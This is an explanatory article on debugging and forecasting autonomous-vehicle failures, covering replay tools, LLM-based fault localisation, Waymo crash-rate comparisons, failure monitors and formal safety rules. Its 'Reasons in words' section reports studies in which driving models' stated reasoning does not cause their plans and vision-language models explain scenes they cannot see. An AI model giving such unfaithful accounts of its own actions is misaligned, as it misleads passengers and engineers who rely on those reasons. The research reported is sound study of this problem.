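In step 3, ROCAS scores each pair of messages from 0 (identical) to 1 (different) by averaging over their fields. If a planner's message contains a lane number and four trajectory points, and only one point differs, the score is

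(0 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.125.

By this definition, a point that has moved a millimetre counts as much as one that has moved into the next lane. Small differences therefore add up even between two runs with the same set-up. ROCAS uses the first few seconds of each comparison to measure this noise and then looks for a sudden change beyond it.

Narrowing the search to one module saves a lot of time. Baidu's Apollo stack has 1,114 settings, 222 of them in the planning module. When Feng and colleagues searched the settings of all modules together, they found no answer within 12 hours.

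Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 accidents of 12 types, 128 of them with Apollo and 16 with LAV. Earlier studies had confirmed the causes, so the researchers could check the tool's answers. ROCAS identified a setting for ten of the types. For the other two, which include seven accidents, no setting could help because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid a vehicle approaching from the side or from behind. The researchers give no overall accuracy. Three types account for 116 of the accidents, so the test covers less variety than one might expect from 144 accidents.

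### Why a replay can disagree with the road

If a recorder stores only a list of objects, engineers can replay prediction and planning but not the perception that produced the list. ROCAS has this limitation because it records positions and outlines, from which the simulator redraws the scene. Its test accidents came from a simulator, so little information was lost. On a real road, however, a reflection on the truck's paint might have caused a perception error, and the simulated truck might lack that reflection.

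The programs in a driving stack also run in parallel, and small differences in timing can change their results. A planner might start every 100 milliseconds and use the newest list of objects. If the list arrived a millisecond too late in the car but arrives in time on an office computer, the replayed planner reacts a full cycle sooner, which is a metre of travel at 10 m/s. Shaw and colleagues note that how an operating system schedules programs or reads files can also affect a driving system. Engineers can reduce the problem by recording the order in which each program received its messages and enforcing that order in the replay.

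Numerical variation is usually tiny. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of additions can matter. In the common 64-bit format,

(1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1.

If a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order, the last digits of a neural network's output may change. This rarely matters unless the output is close to a threshold. For example, LAV would stop at a braking probability of 0.1000001 but not at 0.0999999.

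Other road users are harder to reproduce. In a replay, the driver behind follows the path she took when the car did not brake. If the corrected software brakes, her recorded vehicle may drive into the replayed car, although she would probably have braked too. Engineers can replace her with a simulated driver that reacts, but the result then depends partly on their model of how people drive.

### How many replays are enough

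Researchers have reported that runs with the same set-up can differ, but there is little evidence of how much. Feng and colleagues treat the differences as noise. Seegers and colleagues describe a truck that stopped at the edge of a ramp but drove onto it in some repeated runs. Neither study reports how often repeated runs end differently.

That rate determines how much a successful correction proves. If an unchanged replay reproduces the event in six runs out of ten, a single clean run after a change has a 40 per cent chance of occurring even if the change did nothing. Five clean runs in a row would have a chance of only

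0.4⁵ ≈ 1 per cent.

A useless correction can look successful when the event is rare. If the event recurs in one run out of ten, engineers need 29 clean runs to bring the chance of this below 5 per cent, assuming that the runs are independent. They should therefore repeat the unchanged replay many times before they change anything.

### Several causes, one outcome

A small change to the bin example makes the cause ambiguous. Suppose braking had started 7 metres from the bin instead of 5. At 6 m/s² the car needs 8.3 metres to stop, so it still hits the bin. At 8 m/s² it needs 6.3 metres and stops in time. Correcting either the brakes or prediction would now prevent the collision, so the engineers can't determine from replay which of the two to call the cause.

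Shaw and colleagues call scenario-level failures "many to one" because each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in a drive, but the test has a single result, such as a collision. Common debugging methods compare the code that runs in failed tests with the code that runs in successful ones. This works poorly for a driving stack because most of its modules run on every drive. Shaw and colleagues suggest tracing causal links between the modules' outputs and the outcome, so that engineers can judge each module separately.

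Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of causal explanation in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*. A sufficient explanation is a smallest set of elements in a scene that reproduces the failure when everything else is removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest set whose removal from the full scene changes the outcome.

They illustrate the difference with a simulated car that crashes on a track with numbered obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, as are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although those two could not cause the crash by themselves. An engineer who wants more examples of the failure should keep 3, 5 and 6 and vary the rest, while one who wants to prevent it should look at 1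 and 3.

The same terms apply to the Cruise crash, where Exponent thought that correcting either the side-impact error or the map error would probably have kept the car in place. If so, both errors were necessary for the car to move, and neither was sufficient alone.

Yaacov and colleagues tested their method on 100 crashes on each of 15 simulated tracks, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They needed no access to the car's neural network because they only changed the scene and reran the simulation. The algorithm always finds a necessary explanation as long as an empty track would prevent the crash, so they measured how many simulation runs it needed instead of its accuracy. It needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the saving varied. In one setting it needed 161 runs instead of 442, and in another it needed 324 instead of 340.

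They then used the explanations to look for a similar scene in which the car avoided the original failure. In the simpler of their two simulators, both this method and random changes always succeeded, but the random changes generally had to alter the scene more. In the more demanding simulator, their method succeeded more often than the alternatives but still sometimes failed.

The method has two limitations for investigating a real incident. It assumes that the same scene always produces the same run. It also counts a crash into a different obstacle as a "changed outcome", so an explanation may show how to avoid one particular crash without showing how to drive safely.

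### From a recording to the code

Engineers who know which module failed still have to find the mistake in its code. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Joshua Garcia and colleagues, 2020) sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes. Drawing on that study, Shaw and colleagues report that incorrect settings and badly implemented algorithms caused large shares of the bugs, and that failures were often concentrated in planning. They also report that repairing an implementation error changed 104 lines on average. A tool that points to one suspicious line would therefore often show only a small part of the repair.

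Research on finding such bugs has grown slowly. For their mapping study, Shaw and colleagues screened the 2,000 most relevant results of a search covering January 2015 to February 2025. Only 15 papers met their definition of debugging automated driving systems.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe HINT, a newer fault-localisation tool that uses large language models. They illustrate the problem with an old Apollo bug. A car waited behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The mistake was in the prediction module, although the planner looked overcautious. A faulty filter had discarded the correct predicted path for the vehicle ahead, and the replacement path showed that vehicle getting in the car's way. The prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code, so finding the bug would still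 take a long search after the fault had been traced to that module.

HINT uses the recording and the simulated scenario to reconstruct the scene from above. It then proposes modules that might be responsible and checks each proposal against the recorded messages. A strange output may be the source of the failure, a consequence of an earlier error, an attempt to compensate for one, or irrelevant. HINT then works out what each relevant part of the suspect module should do from the design documents, separately works out what it actually does from the code, and looks for disagreements.

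The researchers tested HINT on 63 planted faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. For seven of the nine real bugs, HINT's top five suggestions included the right class, which is a unit of related code. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, did the same for five. On the planted faults, HINT scored 42 out of 63 and Claude Code scored 18. When the researchers also gave Claude Code HINT's diagnostic scripts, its score rose to 35 on the planted faults but fell to four on the real bugs.

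Nine bugs are too few for a precise estimate, since seven successes out of nine are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate from about 40 to 97 per cent. The benchmark also leaves out perception faults and failures that appear more than five seconds after the faulty behaviour. Zheng and colleagues ran each case at least three times to limit random results, which probably favours bugs that are easy to reproduce. HINT assumes that one module is mainly responsible, which would be wrong for some of the failures with several causes.

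### Twelve incidents with mining trucks

Seegers and colleagues used 12 incidents, all real, from Volvo's driving software for mining trucks, and did not replay any of them. Their system receives the incident report, the truck's recording and the code from before the repair. Conventional programs first extract a timeline of unusual signals and events, then several language-model agents independently propose causes.

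The truck at the ramp shows why independence can help. The edge of the ramp represented a drop that the truck was forbidden to enter. The person who reported the incident had noticed the truck briefly exceeding a reduced speed limit and blamed the speed control. In fact, the software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so the brief excess switched off the search and the software missed the edge. A single agent given the reporter's theory followed it in all three explanations. In the multi-agent system, only one agent saw the theory, and another found the actual cause, although the system ranked it third.

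Overall, the system included the faulty file in its top three explanations in ten cases, compared with eight for the single agent, which used the same language model and tools. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. It located the faulty code more precisely than the single agent in four cases and less precisely in two. Seegers and colleagues accept that chance variation between runs could explain a gap of this size.

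Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs then judged the explanations. One accepted at least one of the top three in nine cases, and the other in only four, so a single judge's verdict isn't a reliable measure of whether an explanation is right. In three cases the system pointed to a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what went wrong. A system can score well at finding the code and still explain the fault wrongly.

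| Study | Input | Cases | Baseline | Result | Origin of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Recorded positions and messages, simulator, settings | 144 accidents | Search of all settings: no answer in 12 hours | Setting found for 10 of 12 types | Simulated accidents from earlier studies |
| Zheng and colleagues | Recording, scenario, design documents, code | 72 faults | Coding agent: 5 of 9 real, 18 of 63 planted | Right class in top five: 7 of 9 real, 42 of 63 planted | 9 real bugs, 63 planted |
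| Seegers and colleagues | Incident report, recording, code | 12 incidents | Single agent: 8 of 12 | Right file in top three: 10 of 12 | Real |
| Yaacov and colleagues | Failing scene, simulator | 1,500 crashes | Exhaustive search | Fewer simulation runs; accuracy not measured | Crashes of simulated neural controllers |

The scores are not comparable, because naming a setting is a different task from naming a file, and the cases differ in difficulty.

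### When no line of code is wrong

The prediction software in the bin example ran as written, so a search for a programming mistake would find nothing. Tools that compare code with its design documents would find no mismatch if the documents also state that rolling objects keep their speed. When the documents are incomplete, HINT can infer unstated requirements from general knowledge, so it might infer that bins slow down. But its test cases all came from programs with a known correct version, so the results do not show whether it can find a requirement that nobody wrote.

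The Volvo system has a related weakness. It builds its timeline from signals that deviate from normal, and Seegers and colleagues warn that a cause whose values stay in their usual range may never appear there. Even so, in two cases where neither engineer accepted any explanation, both thought the timeline narrowed the search to the right area.

ROCAS comes closer, because it can point to a deliberately chosen setting. Feng and colleagues call LAV's braking threshold of 0.1 a misconfiguration, but any threshold involves a trade-off between stopping wrongly for red trucks and missing red lights. In another type of accident, LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the threshold to 0.9. A car with that setting would ignore a real red light unless the network was more than 90 per cent sure it should brake. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on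 200 slightly altered versions of the accident scenes and found higher success rates, but such scenes are a poor test of how the car handles ordinary red lights. The researchers say that the tool can help engineers tune settings but does not repair them.

Changing the scene can identify the trigger whether or not the code is wrong. The engineers could replay the bin with different weights and speeds to find out when the prediction fails, and then decide whether to write a new rule. They could also change human input. If they replayed Waymo's school-bus stop on East Oltorf Street and changed the remote worker's "No" to "Yes", the car would presumably stay where it was, even with the same software.

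It may also be the main option for end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. Feng and colleagues say that for such a system ROCAS could identify the triggering object, but not a module or setting. Engineers would know that a red truck made the car stop, but they would have to test other trucks to find out what the network had responded to.

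## What can be forecast before a drive: fleet rates, warning monitors and stated reasons

A replay needs a drive that has already gone wrong. Before a drive, engineers can estimate from the fleet's record how often its cars crash, fit a monitor that warns when a car is likely to make a mistake, or use a driving model that outputs reasons for its actions in words. The evidence is best for crash rates, but these give the least information about what an individual car will do at a given junction.

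### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in the September post that announced these figures.

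The 95 per cent reduction is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85 and 99 per cent if the human figure is exact. Waymo also needs a police report before it counts a crash as serious, and marks the case as unknown if it cannot get one. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction only to 90 per cent.

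Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), wrote the most recent peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures use the same methods. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently recounts Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

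| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Human comparison | Crashes in the same counties, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most and corrected for unreported injuries | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, uncorrected |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, humans | 3.77 | 1.49 |
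| Reduction | 82% | 81% (interval 68 to 89%) |

Human drivers don't report every crash to the police, but Waymo had to report even a scrape. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, including those they were unsure about, and found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below the human rate, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent.

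The two analyses agree on the overall reduction in injuries but differ widely on San Francisco. Waymo puts the rate for human drivers there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Correcting for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported raises a rate by a factor of about 1.5, so most of the gap must have other causes. Geography is probably the main one, because Waymo weights its figure towards the busy streets its cars use, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The injury reduction in San Francisco is 90 per cent on Waymo's figures and about 76 per cent on the IIHS figures. For police-reportable crashes of every severity, the IIHS found a reduction there of 35 per cent.

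Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

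### Criticisms of the comparison

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on autonomous driving are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues had the same difficulty. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, excluded about a quarter of those, and say that reading every description is unsustainable as fleets grow.

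The companies also write the crash descriptions. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the operators' wording. Human readers may be less influenced by the wording, but they rely on the same descriptions to judge how serious a crash was.

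Empty cars are another difficulty, because a crash can injure fewer people when the driverless car has nobody inside. In Jang's comparison, 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes involved an injury, compared with 66 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44 per cent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anybody is in the car, and that crashes in which any airbag inflated were also 82 per cent rarer. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole reduction in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

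Teoh and colleagues add that beating average human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody has good figures for how many miles they drive.

The criticisms affect the size of the reduction more than its direction. Several methods with different weaknesses show that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on surface streets. These results do not apply to other companies, most of which do not publish their driverless mileage, or to freeways, which both comparisons exclude.

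### From a rate to one car's next action

An injury rate of 0.67 per million miles gives a five-mile trip a risk of about

5 × 0.67 / 1,000,000 = 3.4 in a million.

The same figure applies to a trip along an empty avenue and to one past a row of cones. Suppose a car meets a particular kind of lane closure on one trip in 10,000 and enters the closed lane half the time. The average is one entry in 20,000 trips, which looks excellent, but on a trip known to include such a closure, the chance of entry is about one in two.

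Crash rates also omit odd behaviour that doesn't end in a crash, such as entering a closed freeway lane or passing a stopped school bus.

The record is more informative about the kind of crash to expect. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected at the human rate, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often, but the interval for that estimate runs from a 65 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase.

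Some of these crashes happen because the driver behind cannot predict what the automated car will do. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, describes a Waymo prototype that signalled a right turn, stopped, and then crept forward, as its designers intended, so that its sensors could detect crossing traffic. The driver behind thought the car was starting its turn, moved forward too, and hit it.

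### New releases and new cities

Waymo calculates its crash rates from all its driverless miles, whichever software release the cars were running. The company says that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that researchers commonly pool versions of a safety system. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles at 0.6 injury crashes per million, and a new release doubles the rate for the next 20 million. The pooled rate becomes

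(250 × 0.6 + 20 × 1.2) / 270 = 0.64,

an increase of 7 per cent. Looking at the new release alone would reveal the problem, since it would have about 24 injury crashes instead of 12. Serious crashes are too rare for this. At Waymo's rate of about 0.011 per million miles, 20 million miles would probably pass without one even if the new release had doubled the danger.

Forecasts are weaker in a new city because the streets, the weather and other people's driving all change. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places Waymo enters later. They found a crash rate in Austin 3 per cent above the human rate (4 per cent in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)), but this came from two crashes in about half a million miles, which made it too uncertain to predict much in either direction. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and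 reported 84 per cent fewer injury crashes.

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between its five areas than the human rate does. By Waymo's own figures, its rates range from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, and the human rates from 1.95 to 6.71. This is a fairly good reason to expect a similar Waymo rate in a sixth city like these five, but a weaker reason to expect one in a snowy city, because none of the five gets much snow.

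Insurers deal with limited local experience through credibility weighting, which mixes the local record with the record elsewhere. In one common form,

estimate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × rate elsewhere, with Z = n / (n + k).

Here n is the local mileage, and k is a constant that reflects how much places differ. Suppose a new city has two injury crashes in its first million miles, the rate elsewhere is 0.67 per million miles, and k is three million miles. Z is then 0.25, and the estimated rate for the new city is about 1.0 per million miles. An insurer who expected the city to be very different from other places would choose a smaller k, which would give the two local crashes more weight.

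### What a clean record can show

Suppose a car has met n stopped school buses and waited correctly at every one. If it fails with probability p at each bus, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest p that still gives a clean record at least a 5 per cent chance satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − p) = −ln(0.05) / n.

Since p is never larger than −ln(1 − p), it follows that

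p ≤ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent after 1,000 encounters without a failure. At that rate, a fleet that meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week would illegally pass about six of them. Even if the true rate were one failure per thousand encounters, a test of 1,000 encounters would show no failures 37 per cent of the time.

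The rule also works with distances, as in ISO's false-braking example. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one. Waymo had driven less than that by June 2026. If one event occurs, the fleet must drive about 474 million miles in total. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw conclusions about deaths separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles to the end of 2024, but at the human rate of 0.022 per million miles, only 1.1 would be expected over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

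A "100 per cent reduction" can therefore mean very little. Waymo reports that figure for serious crashes in three areas where it had none.

| | Miles (millions) | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million | Human rate, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Each limit is three divided by the mileage. The evidence of an improvement is strong in Los Angeles but barely sufficient in Austin. In Atlanta, the rate could still be higher than the human rate despite the clean record.

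All this assumes independent trials. But suppose the 1,000 school-bus encounters consist of 20 visits to each of 50 stops. If the car's software handles one visit to a stop correctly, it will probably handle the next one too. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such clusters,

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r),

where m is the number of visits per cluster and r is the correlation between them. With m = 20 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 encounters are worth about 95, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 to about 3 per cent.

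This kind of correction doesn't help if the weakness appears only under a condition that was missing from every trial. A million crossings with working traffic lights are almost useless for predicting what happens in a blackout, when the whole fleet may fail within the same hour. Similarly, a thousand school-bus encounters without incident before August 2025 could not have revealed the conflict created by Waymo's software release that month.

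Simulation can supply far more trials. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that tested Autoware's planner in about 6,000 episodes. The planner had an estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, over 2,000 times the human rate. Its real rate could be higher, because it received perfect information about its surroundings, or lower, because the simulated drivers may collide with it more readily than real drivers would. Simulating many miles removes most of the chance variation, but it doesn't correct errors in how the simulator models traffic.

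### Monitors that warn of trouble

Ordinary diagnostics warn of some failures during a drive. In Banerjee and colleagues' data from Californian road tests between 2014 and 2016, a watchdog error in a Volkswagen triggered a request for the test driver to take over. A Nissan in the same data failed to detect the vehicle ahead, and only the test driver noticed. The researchers attributed 64 per cent of the 5,328 handovers to the machine-learning systems for perception and decisions. A monitor for such errors has to assess the car's driving without a correct answer to compare it with.

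Many monitors estimate how unfamiliar a scene is. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary driving, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange ones badly. The score is the average squared difference between the N pixels of the original, x, and those of the rebuilt image, y:

score = (1/N) × Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

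Engineers record the scores from normal driving and set a threshold that, say, only one normal image in 1,000 exceeds. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach in a simulator. The monitor predicted 77 per cent of the failures, up to six seconds in advance.

Other monitors measure disagreement between several networks trained on the same task, each starting from different random values. The networks tend to agree on scenes like those in their training data and to diverge elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs serves as a score for how unfamiliar a scene is. If five networks output steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1 degrees, the average is probably reliable. If they output −10, 2, 15, 4 and −1, the average is still 2 degrees, but the car should slow down.

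Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested such ensembles in a driving simulator. The ensembles detected most failures several seconds ahead without false alarms, and did better than an autoencoder. But the simulated car only had to keep to a track. The rule of three also applies to false alarms. If a monitor raised no false alarms in a hypothetical 1,000 normal one-second periods, its true false-alarm rate could still be 0.3 per cent per second, or about 11 an hour, which few passengers would tolerate.

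A scene can also be unusual when every object in it is familiar. For example, a driving stack may stop for traffic lights being carried on a lorry. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) addresses such cases. A fast monitor converts the current scene into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists from normal experience. If the scene looks unusual, a slower language model decides whether the vehicle needs to change its plan. Meanwhile, the planner keeps a safe fallback available so that the vehicle still has room to stop after the language model's delay.

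How early a warning must come depends on the car's speed and how hard it may brake. To stop before a hazard, a car needs at least

warning time = delay + speed / braking.

A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) takes about 5 seconds to stop, assuming half a second of delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s². Braking at 6 m/s² cuts this to 2.7 seconds, but the same braking from 60 mph takes about 5 seconds. A car that kept its speed would reach the stopping point sooner. A six-second warning is therefore useful at either speed, while a one-second warning mainly helps make the crash less severe.

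Such monitors might have helped in some of the earlier incidents. In Tempe, a monitor that treated repeated changes of classification as a sign of trouble could have raised an alarm more than two seconds before the software recognised an emergency. A monitor for unfamiliar scenes might also have flagged the closure signs in Phoenix. But it would probably have missed the school bus error, because the fleet meets thousands of buses with their stop arms out each week and the car's mistake was in how it ranked its rules. A warning would also have added little in San Antonio, where the car had already detected the floodwater.

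### Driving models trained end to end

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) demonstrated an early end-to-end driving model at Nvidia in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They recorded people driving and trained one network to turn the image from a front camera directly into a steering command. Newer models use more sensors and output a planned path for the next several seconds.

The case for this design is that separate modules discard information before passing their results on. Uber's perception module gave its planner only a label, a position and a predicted path for Elaine Herzberg. An end-to-end model could in principle react to her bicycle's wheels, her stride and the direction she faced without first choosing a label. Engineers can also train the whole model to drive well, whereas a perception module may score well on its own test and still make the mistakes that most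 affect planning.

Nobody can read the rule a driving model has learned, and the rule may be a bad one that works on the training data. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear example. In recordings of human driving, a stationary car usually remains stationary in the next moment, since it is often waiting at a light. A model trained to copy those recordings can learn that low speed is a reason to stay still. It then stops and does not start again, even on a clear road, although every sensor works and the software is exactly what the developers trained. The paper also reports that models trained on the same data could perform differently depending on the random values at the start of training, so a test of one model does not fully predict how another will drive.

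A modular stack gives engineers better evidence for a forecast. They can test whether the perception module detects a cyclist, whether the prediction module outputs a turn for her, and whether the planner yields, then estimate how the modules will behave in a combination they have not tried. The table of Uber's classifications exists because the stack recorded them. But the school-bus recall shows the limit of this approach, because the dangerous behaviour came from the interaction of rules that each made sense alone.

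Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, trained perception, prediction and planning together as one network that still outputs objects and their expected paths as intermediate results. An engineer can inspect these outputs, but they help forecast the car's behaviour only to the extent that the planner depends on them. For example, a network can detect a cyclist correctly but brake because of something else.

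### Reasons in words

Driving models built on language models can generate a description of their next action and the reason for it, such as "slowing down because a cyclist is merging". The description may match the action even if the stated reason didn't cause it. Engineers can check the match by comparing the description with the planned path, but to check the cause they have to replay the scene with and without the cyclist. If the model slows in 95 of 100 replays with the cyclist and 90 of 100 without her, her presence made little difference.

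*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a test of driving models trained to write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing the reasoning changed the planning scores only slightly, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. The models also attended more to that information than to the reasoning. The researchers suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the plan. If so, a passenger who read the reasoning would learn little about why the car was turning.

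A model can also give explanations that aren't based on what its cameras show. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, gave 12 models that process images and text more than 20,000 questions about driving, then repeated the questions with damaged images and with no images at all. The models often still gave plausible answers, based on general knowledge or hints in the question. Such a model may explain a scene just as fluently when a camera is failing.

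Training can make a model's stated reasons match its actions more often. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that writes down causes before it plans a path. The paper reports that rewarding the model for good reasoning, and for actions that agreed with it, raised the consistency between reasoning and action by 37 per cent. If consistency started at 60 per cent, for example, nearly one reason in five would still disagree with the action after that rise. A model can also become more consistent by learning to describe its plan better, which would not make the description the cause of the plan.

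A car's stated reason helps people predict its behaviour only if the reason carries over to the next situation. If a car says it is waiting "because the school bus has its stop arm out", a listener will expect it to wait for the next stop arm too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of inference by having people use a language model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. The predictions were often wrong, and explanations that sounded more plausible did not lead to better ones. The result may not transfer to driving, but it is a good reason to measure whether people predict a car better with its explanations than without them, rather than whether they find the explanations convincing.

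A model's stated reasons can still suggest errors for engineers to investigate. If a model outputs "no school bus ahead" when there is a bus in front of the car, engineers can look for an error in the camera data, possibly before the car moves. They should treat the stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by replay.

### Formal safety rules

A formal safety rule states in mathematics what a car must never do, whichever kind of software proposes the action. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set out a well-known group of such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One of them gives the minimum distance to the vehicle ahead:

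d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − w² / (2B).

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car in front. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time t, and then it brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

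d = 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 ≈ 26 metres.

If the gap falls below 26 metres, the rule requires the car behind to brake. Engineers can prove that a car that obeys the rule will not hit the car in front, provided the assumptions hold. This is a stronger forecast than any crash rate, because it covers every situation that fits the assumptions, including untested ones. The proof also applies to a car driven by an end-to-end model that no one can interpret, because a small separate program can check each action the model proposes and replace any that the rule forbids.

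Engineers have to choose the assumptions. If they count on only 2 m/s² of braking from the car behind, perhaps because its tyres may be worn, the required distance rises to 58 metres, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. If they assume more braking than the road allows, the proof no longer applies. The rule also depends on having the correct distance and speeds. A car that has not detected the lorry ahead calculates no minimum distance to it, so it can hit the lorry while its own calculations show that it is following the rule.

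Rules can also conflict, as they did when Waymo's cars had reasons both to wait for a school bus and to get out of its way. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposes that developers write down which rules take priority over others, and that the car choose the action that violates the least important ones. Waymo's school-bus hotfix made a similar change.

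Even a perfect ranking depends on the car perceiving the scene correctly. Suppose the planner never breaks the rule "do not move while a school bus's signals are active". If the car wrongly concludes that the signals are off at one bus in 1,000, it will still pass about that share of buses illegally, and its log will show that it followed the rule each time. Engineers can reduce this dependence by writing the rule in terms of evidence, such as "do not move until two cameras have seen the stop arm fold away". They can also forecast that a car with this rule will sometimes wait behind a bus whose arm is hidden by a tree.
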